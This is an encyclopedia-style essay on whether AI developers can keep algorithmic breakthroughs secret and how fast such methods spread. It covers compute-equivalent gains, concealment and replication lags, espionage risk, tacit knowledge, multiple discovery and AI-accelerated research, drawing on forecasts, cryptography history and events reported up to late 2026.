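# Secrecy, origin and spread of algorithmic breakthroughs among AI developers

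## What a breakthrough is and how it spreads

An algorithmic breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new training method, architecture or way of using a model that gives models a new capability or greatly reduces the compute they need. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The word can also mean the hardware that performs them. The leading laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

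Breakthroughs can spread quickly between companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model (a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers). The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. People who study AI disagree about how typical that case was, who is likely to make the next breakthrough, and whether they could keep it secret.

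### How compute, data and algorithms combine

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters, until the network predicts its training data well. Ben Cottier, in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, names four inputs to training: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. If the algorithms stay the same, a model's ability rises fairly smoothly with compute. Dario Amodei illustrates this with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach each level of ability. If it halves the compute, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million to train.

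*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses performance as p = f_a(b), where b is the compute budget in operations and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the function that turns a budget into performance. The budget depends on money and hardware prices, b = f_h(i), where i is the investment in dollars. Together these give p = f_a(f_h(i)), provided the developer has enough data.

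A forecaster who relies on compute alone projects b forward and reads p off the curve for past models. This method fails when f_a changes abruptly, and the standard example is OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute. It estimates that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. But o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so a forecaster who knew exactly how much training compute OpenAI would use would still have expected almost no improvement. The ninefold figure is rough, and part of the gain comes from the extra compute that a reasoning model uses while answering, which a curve of training compute leaves out.

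Forecasters can include an average rate of algorithmic progress in a forecast, but nobody knows that rate well. The best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter essay is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay attributes much of the fall to better data rather than new algorithms. An outsider who sees a sudden jump in scores may therefore be unable to tell whether better data or a new algorithm caused it.

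Followers do not automatically catch up with the leader when a better algorithm spreads. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect gives every developer more performance for its existing budget. The largest investors benefit from this second effect too, so they can stay ahead even when everyone knows the method.

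### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the improvement without the new method. If training a model to score 60% on some test used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method takes 1 × 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in steps:

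1. Train a model with compute C, without the new method, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the new method, and record the higher performance p\*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the example, C is 10²⁴ and C′ is 3 × 10²⁴. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. A function is necessary because some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, give larger gains as training compute grows.

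The size of a gain depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique of tuning a model on human examples and preferences, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but gave no improvement on many other language tests. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements also doesn't reliably give their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to language models, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

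Most improvements are small. Amodei estimates that a leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that most of the individual changes they tested saved less than a factor of two. But small savings accumulate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later.

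A change of paradigm alters the curve itself or gives developers something new to scale. The Transformer, the network architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced earlier designs for language and improved more than they did with each increase in compute. Reasoning training added a second stage, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct ones. The line between this and an ordinary saving in compute is blurred, because a big enough saving also makes new abilities possible. The distinction still matters for followers, because a new kind of training is cheap at first. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that raising spending on the reasoning stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, so several companies with a strong base model could build good reasoning models for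 a time.

### The stages of an idea's life

A widely adopted idea typically passes through five stages. Someone states it, someone shows it working in a small model, a well-funded developer shows it working in a large one, a company sells the result, and finally a usable recipe becomes public. Different organisations may carry out different stages. A developer could separately hide the fact that the method works, the method itself, the data, the code, and the practical skill of the people who use them.

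When an idea is first proposed, the idea itself is the only thing to keep secret. If its author publishes it, anyone can read it, but nobody yet knows whether it works, and many other published proposals do not work.

A small demonstration supplies some evidence that a method works, and a laboratory can keep the result, the method and the code among a handful of people. But that evidence can mislead. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory inside a Transformer. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew. So even after a small demonstration is published, a company with large computers can learn which published methods work at scale and keep that useful knowledge secret.

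The demonstration at scale settles that question, and knowing that it succeeded can be more useful than knowing the details. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, is the best-studied example. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but didn't realize how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scaling were. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover either the model's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. That would have been a multiple discovery, in which two or more parties independently find the same thing.

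Releasing a product reveals that the method behind it works, because customers can test it. The company can keep the method, data and code secret, but the product's outputs still leak some information. Training another model on those outputs, which is called distillation, can pass on abilities without revealing how the first developer obtained them. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it was trained on, with 3% of the training compute. A company can give imitators less to work with by withholding part of the output. For example, o1 showed users its final answer but not its full working.

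Once the recipe is public, followers no longer have to guess the method, but the developer may still hold back its data and code. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need not come with a recipe. Published recipes also tend to be tidier than the work behind them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a practical guide to training language models, points out that research reports describe what worked and omit the late-night debugging.

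The rest is largely tacit knowledge, practical skill that written instructions do not convey and that moves mainly with people. Scholars of nuclear weapons have long written about its importance. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts how Iranian engineers had the materials and instructions for uranium centrifuges, but their machines kept failing until they found that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a rotor. The engineers learned this by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work.

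Something similar holds for machine learning. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the knowledge missing from research papers into three kinds. Relational knowledge is the detail that authors leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for what is going wrong, which a newcomer can recover by running the code and watching it fail. Collective knowledge is the habits that a research community shares. The team built an AI agent system to recover all three and tried it on 40 recent papers. The performance of its reconstructions differed from that of the official code by 10% on average. A persistent follower can evidently recover much of what a paper omits, but this system drew on public code from related papers, which someone pursuing a secret method might not have.

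### Three measures of time

The concealment period is the time between a method's first success inside a laboratory and the first public sign of it. The replication lag is the time from that first public sign until someone else builds a working equivalent. The capability lag is the time between when the first model reaches a given score and when the first follower reaches it.

Take two imaginary companies, Aster and Birch:

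- 10 January 2031: Aster's researchers get a new training method to work in an internal model.
- 10 May 2031: a larger internal model, trained the same way, scores 80% on a hard mathematics test.
- 10 July 2031: Aster releases that model without explaining the method, and nothing about it has leaked before.
- 10 November 2031: Birch gets its own version of the method to work, in a model that scores 70%.
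- 10 February 2032: Birch's next model scores 80%.

The concealment period is six months, from January to July, and the replication lag is four months, from July to November. The capability lag at 80% is nine months, from May to February, although an outsider who dates Aster's score by its release would count seven. Birch could also have caught up in capability without replicating anything, by distilling Aster's outputs or by using far more compute on an older method.

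Real cases are harder to date. Cottier estimates that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published, and that Meta's deliberate copy, OPT-175B, took 23 months. The replication lag therefore depends on whether a different model of the same type counts as an equivalent. Cottier also estimates that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper by about nine months, so outsiders would have believed OpenAI was the only developer with such a model for longer than it was.

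These intervals determine warning time, which is how long governments and others have to prepare between learning of a new capability and its reaching people who might misuse it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers with the most compute, and argue that society's defences depend on using the time before those capabilities spread. Outsiders know nothing during the concealment period, so they can prepare only during the replication lag, while one developer still has the method to itself. Aster has sole use of its method for ten months, but the public can use only the last four to prepare. If Aster had told a government in January, as the information-sharing arrangements that Pilz and colleagues recommend might require, officials could have used all ten. A long replication lag delays misuse by others but also prolongs one company's sole control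 of the method.

Multiple discovery changes these calculations. If Birch had privately found the same method in April 2031, Aster would have been the only developer with it for three months rather than ten, and neither Aster nor the public would have known.

Expectations fall into four broad views. Some people think the leading laboratories will find the key ideas and keep them secret. Others think ideas spread within months, whether or not their finders try to hide them. A third group expects the next paradigm to come from researchers outside the leading laboratories who are pursuing different approaches. A fourth group thinks computing power decides who leads, because even a widely known method most benefits the developer that can run it at the largest scale.

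## The view that leading laboratories will find the key ideas and keep them

Some people expect the next breakthrough to come from a few rich companies, because only those companies can afford the experiments. They also expect the companies to keep it secret long enough to matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned of industrial espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, pulls ahead using methods it does not publish.

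None of these forecasters thinks secrecy is easy. Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened their security. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies follow OpenBrain's research for years. But a spy agency has no more reason to publish a method than the company has, so a foreign government can learn a secret without it becoming public.

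Although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect secrecy, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, recommends that developers publish the training methods they use at the frontier. The recommendation is part of *AI 2040*, its plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

The argument has four premises:

1. Finding a method, and confirming that it works in a large model, takes experiments that use a great deal of compute.
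2. Only a few companies can run such experiments.
3. A company can confine the result to a small number of people.
4. Once AI systems do much of the research, a lead grows, because the better model helps find the next method sooner.

### What a secret is worth

Aschenbrenner assumes that algorithms become about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, more efficient each year. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth 10 times the compute and a four-year lead is worth 100 times, which matches his estimate that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' compute costs about threefold.

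Those large figures depend on the lead lasting for years. The same formula gives a factor of only 1.8 for a six-month lead. Amodei estimated at the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which would make a six-month lead worth a factor of two. That advantage is useful, but a rival could cancel it by doubling its spending.

A new paradigm could matter more than any such multiplier. Aschenbrenner expected developers to hit a "data wall", where they would run short of text to train on and extra compute would stop helping. A company that found a way past it, perhaps through reinforcement learning or synthetic data, could keep improving its models, while a company without the method would be stuck however many chips it bought.

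### Who can find and confirm a method

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that nearly all algorithmic progress at the frontier was happening inside the leading laboratories, and that academia had become "surprisingly irrelevant". In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model by September 2027, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Yet algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

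Few companies have enough computing power to train frontier models. Amodei counted three to five that could produce them, all American, before DeepSeek joined the group. But he also told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues first measured the scaling trends behind today's models when training a model cost $1,000 or $10,000, an amount he compared to an academic grant. So an outsider may be able to find an important idea cheaply. Large computers matter more for confirming that the idea still works at full scale, as the history of multi-query attention suggests.

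Multiple discovery can also happen among a small number of companies. The costs that exclude most outsiders still leave several well-equipped companies working on much the same problems. As an invented example, suppose four rivals each have a 15% chance of finding the leader's method on their own within six months. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. The first two premises therefore do not by themselves give anyone a lasting secret.

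### How few people need to know

According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets in 2024, but probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the key details of a given breakthrough. He compared the laboratories with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets.

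*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, counts a laboratory's secrets as secure if an attacker cannot obtain one kilobyte, or fewer than 200 words, of the most important 10 kilobytes of each month's research. Stealing the model itself would require moving about two terabytes. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its algorithmic ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean forecasts that this number will rise to 2,000 in 2026, then fall to 200 and finally to about 100 during 2027, as AI takes over research and the company restricts access.

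The size of the group matters because any member could be a spy. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of these employees are passing secrets to the other side, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If each person carries that risk independently, the chance that a group of n people contains no spy is 0.995ⁿ. That is under 1% for 1,000 people, 37% for 200, 61% for 100 and 82% for 40. Keeping the group to Aschenbrenner's "dozens" would therefore make a spy much less likely.

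Whether dozens are enough depends on the method. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a small team can hold some trade secrets, but many techniques are useful only once engineers and other staff apply them. They also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to leak or steal. The attention mechanism central to the Transformer, for example, is simple enough that an overheard phone call could have revealed it.

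Aschenbrenner's historical example also concerns a small piece of information, a single number known to a few people in wartime. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. Fermi was reluctant to keep the result secret, but his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the measurement wrong, and the German project chose heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. Some historians think the error mattered less, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain Bothe's result and the army still preferred heavy water.

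### Two secrets from cryptography

Two secrets from cryptography, the science of codes, are better tests because later disclosures show when each began and ended. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, which is the idea behind public-key cryptography. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the agency, found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in the United States, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ had the idea to itself for six years and the working method for less than four. It did not reveal its part until 1997.

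The other secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from the differences between the results. IBM's researchers knew the technique by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and commercial use. They built the cipher to resist it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also knew the technique. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept it secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing it would have reduced the American advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, about 16 years after IBM had it.

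Both organisations restricted access to what they knew, and no leak is known to have ended either secret. Outsiders later made the same discoveries independently. The difference in how long the secrets lasted probably had more to do with what outsiders were working on than with security. Computer networks were spreading in the 1970s, and anyone who wanted to protect them faced the problem of distributing keys. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was working on it independently of Diffie and Hellman. Very few people outside government studied attacks on ciphers like IBM's, and they had no sign that a powerful general attack existed. IBM's cipher was public, including the tables that made it resistant to such an attack, but critics who wondered about the unexplained tables tended to suspect a hidden weakness.

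Two cases can't establish a rule, and they are a biased sample. Historians can date them only because outsiders eventually made the same discoveries and the original finders then came forward, so any secret that nobody has rediscovered is missing from the record.

AI companies differ from GCHQ in ways that make secrets harder to keep. Ellis and Cocks were civil servants bound by official secrets law, while AI researchers can leave for a competitor. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and took with them their conviction that larger models would keep improving. GCHQ also had no product to sell and no commercial rival trying to solve the same problem first.

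IBM is the closer match, since it was a company with customers and its researchers could resign. Its customers could use the cipher without learning about the attack. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a subtle training trick may leave no obvious trace in an AI model's behaviour, whereas outsiders easily notice something like the concept of a reasoning model. A method that only makes training cheaper could therefore stay secret for a long time, as differential cryptanalysis did, but a new capability is harder to keep secret because selling it reveals it to rivals.

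Trading firms avoid this exposure because they use their methods for their own trades and show customers nothing. An AI company would avoid it too if it used its best model only for its own research.

### Tacit knowledge and the hiring of staff

A secret method might also keep some of its value after a written description leaks. The classic argument for this is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers, they concluded that designing a bomb depends on judgement that people learn by working with experienced designers. If every programme stopped and the last designers died, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon, even with all the documents.

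The slow copying of the atomic bomb supports this view. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Britain did not test one until 1952, even though British scientists had returned from Los Alamos with first-hand experience. These intervals overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, though, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

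If training a frontier model is similar, a rival that steals a recipe will still lose time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that a stolen recipe is of little direct use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. But machine learning gives faster feedback than weapons design, because an engineer can test a guess on a small model within hours or days. The AI agents that Li and colleagues built could also already recover much of what research papers leave out.

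The usual reply is that a rival can hire the people who have the knowledge. Aschenbrenner himself imagined a Chinese company offering $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent recruiting emails to nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model. AI researchers have more freedom than weapons designers, who worked for governments that could stop them from selling their skills abroad. California, where many AI researchers work, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

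Tacit knowledge therefore protects a company better against spies than against rich competitors. Its importance also does not fit easily with Amodei's remark about a few lines of code, because a competent rival would need little tacit knowledge to use a secret that short. When a secret depends on years of practice, a stolen file is less useful to a competitor, but each experienced employee is more valuable. A team's shared habits are harder to acquire by hiring, since one recruit brings only part of them.

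### When AI speeds up research

In *AI 2027*, a lead becomes more valuable as AI takes over research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues measure how much AI speeds up research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 in June.

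Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, L months later. The delay stays at L months, but if the leader's multiplier is m, the follower is behind by m × L months of ordinary progress. A six-month delay amounts to one year of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 2, and five years at a multiplier of 10. In August 2027 of the scenario, the Chinese project is two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from about 10 to 25 over those two months, so the gap is between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

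Faster research also makes secrecy easier, because OpenBrain can benefit from its best model without selling it and needs fewer human researchers. In March 2027 it finds a way for a model to pass its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers instead of text, and a better way to train each model on the results of the work that took its predecessor the most computation. It conceals these breakthroughs for about four months, until it releases a product based on them in July. Even then, keeping secrets from China takes extreme measures, including government wiretaps of OpenBrain's employees to catch the last Chinese spy.

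However, the lead need not keep growing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues note that faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If ordinary research would exhaust the available improvements in five to ten years, research 100 times faster would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. After that, followers could close the gap while the leader would have little left to find.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The speed-up of research was one of the quantities that lagged.

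In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone (about 2^0.8). They estimated that this speedup came five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

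In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, whose lead in months need not grow if its rivals are speeding up equally.

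METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows a company keeping its methods secret. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers learned how fast research was moving but little about the methods behind it.

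### Aschenbrenner's forecast in hindsight

Aschenbrenner correctly expected the next paradigm to come from reinforcement learning inside the leading laboratories, and OpenAI previewed o1 three months later. He also expected the gaps between companies, between countries, and between secret and open models to widen sharply, with a few American laboratories far ahead. The standard counterexample is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that came out soon after o1. Even Anthropic, which supports strict export controls, wrote in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" on model intelligence.

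But Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would be far ahead unless they leaked their secrets at once, and he thought such leaks likely by mid-2026. A narrow gap therefore refutes the forecast only if followers caught up without stolen secrets. Better security could restore the lead if followers relied on leaks, but not if they found the methods themselves, as Diffie and Hellman did. Lifland and colleagues still expect leaks, and wrote in their November 2026 update that if an American company soon built an AI able to replace the best human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe.

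## The view that ideas spread within months, secret or not

Other people think secrecy gives a company only a short lead, because competitors will soon have the same ideas anyway. Some of the best-known statements of this view come from inside the industry.

In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked internal Google document and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the document had appeared within Google in early April. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, because hobbyists and academics were improving freely available models faster than either company could.

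Sernau's main evidence was what happened after the parameters of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in early March 2023. Ten days later Stanford released a version tuned to follow instructions, and within another week a programmer had LLaMA running on a MacBook. In April Berkeley released Koala, which cost $100 to train. More than half the time, users preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference.

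Low-rank adaptation, a way of tuning a model with little computation, made much of this possible. It leaves a large table of parameters unchanged and learns two thin tables, whose product it adds to the original. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, 256 times as many as the 65,536 in two tables of 4,096 by 8. Anyone with a good laptop could therefore try an idea in an evening, and Sernau expected so many people to try so many ideas that Google's secrets would lose their value. Sernau also thought Google could not keep those secrets, because its researchers regularly left for competitors, which could be assumed to know everything Google knew.

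Sernau's evidence only weakly supported his conclusion. The hobbyists built on a model that Meta had paid to train. Another of his examples, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so its developers distilled ChatGPT rather than discovering OpenAI's methods. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues soon tested such imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and found that they picked up ChatGPT's style, which impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Sernau also forecast that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's unless OpenAI became more open, but in late 2026 the strongest models are still closed.

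Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a more careful version of the argument in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. Liang called closed-source moats "temporary" and said that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek published its designs because Liang thought its real advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate. But when the interviewer suggested that technology alone could not create a significant gap, Liang replied that copying still takes time and money. Liang said that nothing about Nvidia's chips is secret in theory, but that it still takes time to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation of technology.

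Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the world's best, with a factor of two from weaker model designs and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, Chinese developers were about a year behind in efficiency. Some of that gap may reflect practical skill rather than undiscovered methods, but a year is longer than the view that ideas spread "within months" would suggest.

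Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in December 2024, just after DeepSeek released a strong model called V3. He wrote on X that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and extremely hard to do something new without knowing whether it will work. A month later, after DeepSeek-R1 came out, he called its impact "wildly overstated", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*, and said OpenAI had reached R1's level long before.

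By July 2026 Altman seemed to think secrets mattered little. In a podcast interview that the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), he said that competitors distilling OpenAI's models was not among his ten greatest worries. He expected intelligence to become a commodity, and named computing capacity and users' habits as OpenAI's main advantages. Altman has an obvious interest in telling investors that imitators are no threat, so these later remarks are weak evidence about how fast methods spread.

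These arguments combine three mechanisms that call for different responses. Competitors may find a method independently, work it out after hearing that someone has succeeded, or learn it through a leak. Better security slows leaks, and holding back a product delays news of a success, but neither stops independent discovery.

### Independent discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Scientists build on the same earlier work and face many of the same problems, so when the necessary pieces exist, several people are likely to put them together. Merton thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have been made by others too if publication had not led them to stop.

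Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Two people or groups had made 179 of them, and three had made 51. In only about a fifth of the cases did the discoveries come within a year of each other, and in about a third they were at least ten years apart. GCHQ's six-year lead in public-key cryptography and IBM's 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis are therefore not unusual.

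Competition can greatly shorten the time it takes to rediscover a secret method. Suppose five rivals are looking for one company's secret method, and each would take 24 months on average to find it. They work independently and at a constant rate, so a rival's chance of success in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. Their combined rate is 5/24 a month, and the first rival would succeed after 24/5 = 4.8 months on average. The chance that none has found the method after t months is e^(−5t/24), which is 54% at three months, 29% at six and 8% at twelve.

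The method reaches all five rivals much more slowly. After the first succeeds, four are still looking, and the next success takes another 24/4 = 6 months on average. The expected time until the last rival succeeds is

24/5 + 24/4 + 24/3 + 24/2 + 24/1 = 54.8 months.

If nobody publishes or leaks a method, the first company to find it is the only one that has it for less than five months on average, but a small group of companies could keep it from the rest for years.

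The calculation is fragile because real rivals are not independent. Researchers at the leading laboratories read the same papers, use the same tests and move between the same employers, so they may overlook the same things. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that all five rivals share a mistaken belief that makes them ignore the right approach for three years, after which they search as before. The expected time to the first rediscovery becomes

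0.75 × 4.8 + 0.25 × (36 + 4.8) = 13.8 months,

and the chance that the secret lasts a year rises from 8% to 31%. Adding rivals with the same belief helps surprisingly little. Even with 50 of them the average would be 9.5 months, because extra rivals do nothing to shorten the three years.

A possible example is multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's 2024 redesign of the Transformer's attention mechanism, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. A researcher told Liang's interviewer that most organisations would have rejected the project at the outset, because they lacked the confidence to change a part of the Transformer that hardly anyone had successfully modified. Liang said the idea began with one young researcher and that a team then spent months making it work. If DeepSeek had kept the design secret, even rivals with plenty of computers might have taken a long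 time to try it.

### The double refutation of October 2026

A recent multiple discovery came from AI systems. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof, found by its AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Checking every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms existed, but their running times still grew exponentially with n, and the hypothesis held that this was unavoidable.

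Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n. Anthropic said an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October. OpenAI's release came ten days later, so it cannot have prompted the discovery. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the result becoming public.

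The two companies probably found the answer so close together because their models had recently become good enough to solve a question computer scientists had known since 1999, rather than by luck alone. Such an advance raises every rival's chance of success at once, so the calculation above, which assumes a constant rate, would underestimate how often near-simultaneous discoveries happen. In December the companies also announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

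But the refutation is a mathematical result, so it is only indirect evidence about training methods. Both companies knew what question to ask, whereas a researcher trying to improve training may not know which part of it to change. A computer can also check a finished proof, while a promising training method may need an expensive run to show that it works in a large model. The case does show that two companies' AI systems can independently solve a problem that human experts had failed to solve for decades. If such systems take over the design of training methods, rivals with similar systems may make the same discoveries more often, though they may also miss the same ideas.

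### News that something works

Altman's remark about copying concerns a different mechanism, in which a competitor can justify spending much more on finding a method once it knows the method works. Suppose a research director thinks an idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, a full test costs $5 million, and success would be worth $30 million. The expected return is $3 million, less than the cost of the test, so the director does not run it. If a rival's product then raises the chance to nine in ten, the expected return rises to $27 million and the test is worth running, even though the director has learned nothing about how the rival did it.

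The early history of the telescope shows that people may need little information to reproduce an invention. In October 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker, asked the Dutch government for a patent on the telescope. Another inventor, Jacob Metius, applied within weeks, and the government refused Lipperhey's request because other people already knew how to make the instrument. Galileo heard about it in 1609 and, by his own account, soon worked out how to build one from what he knew of lenses. Lenses were easy to buy, so anyone who heard the news could experiment.

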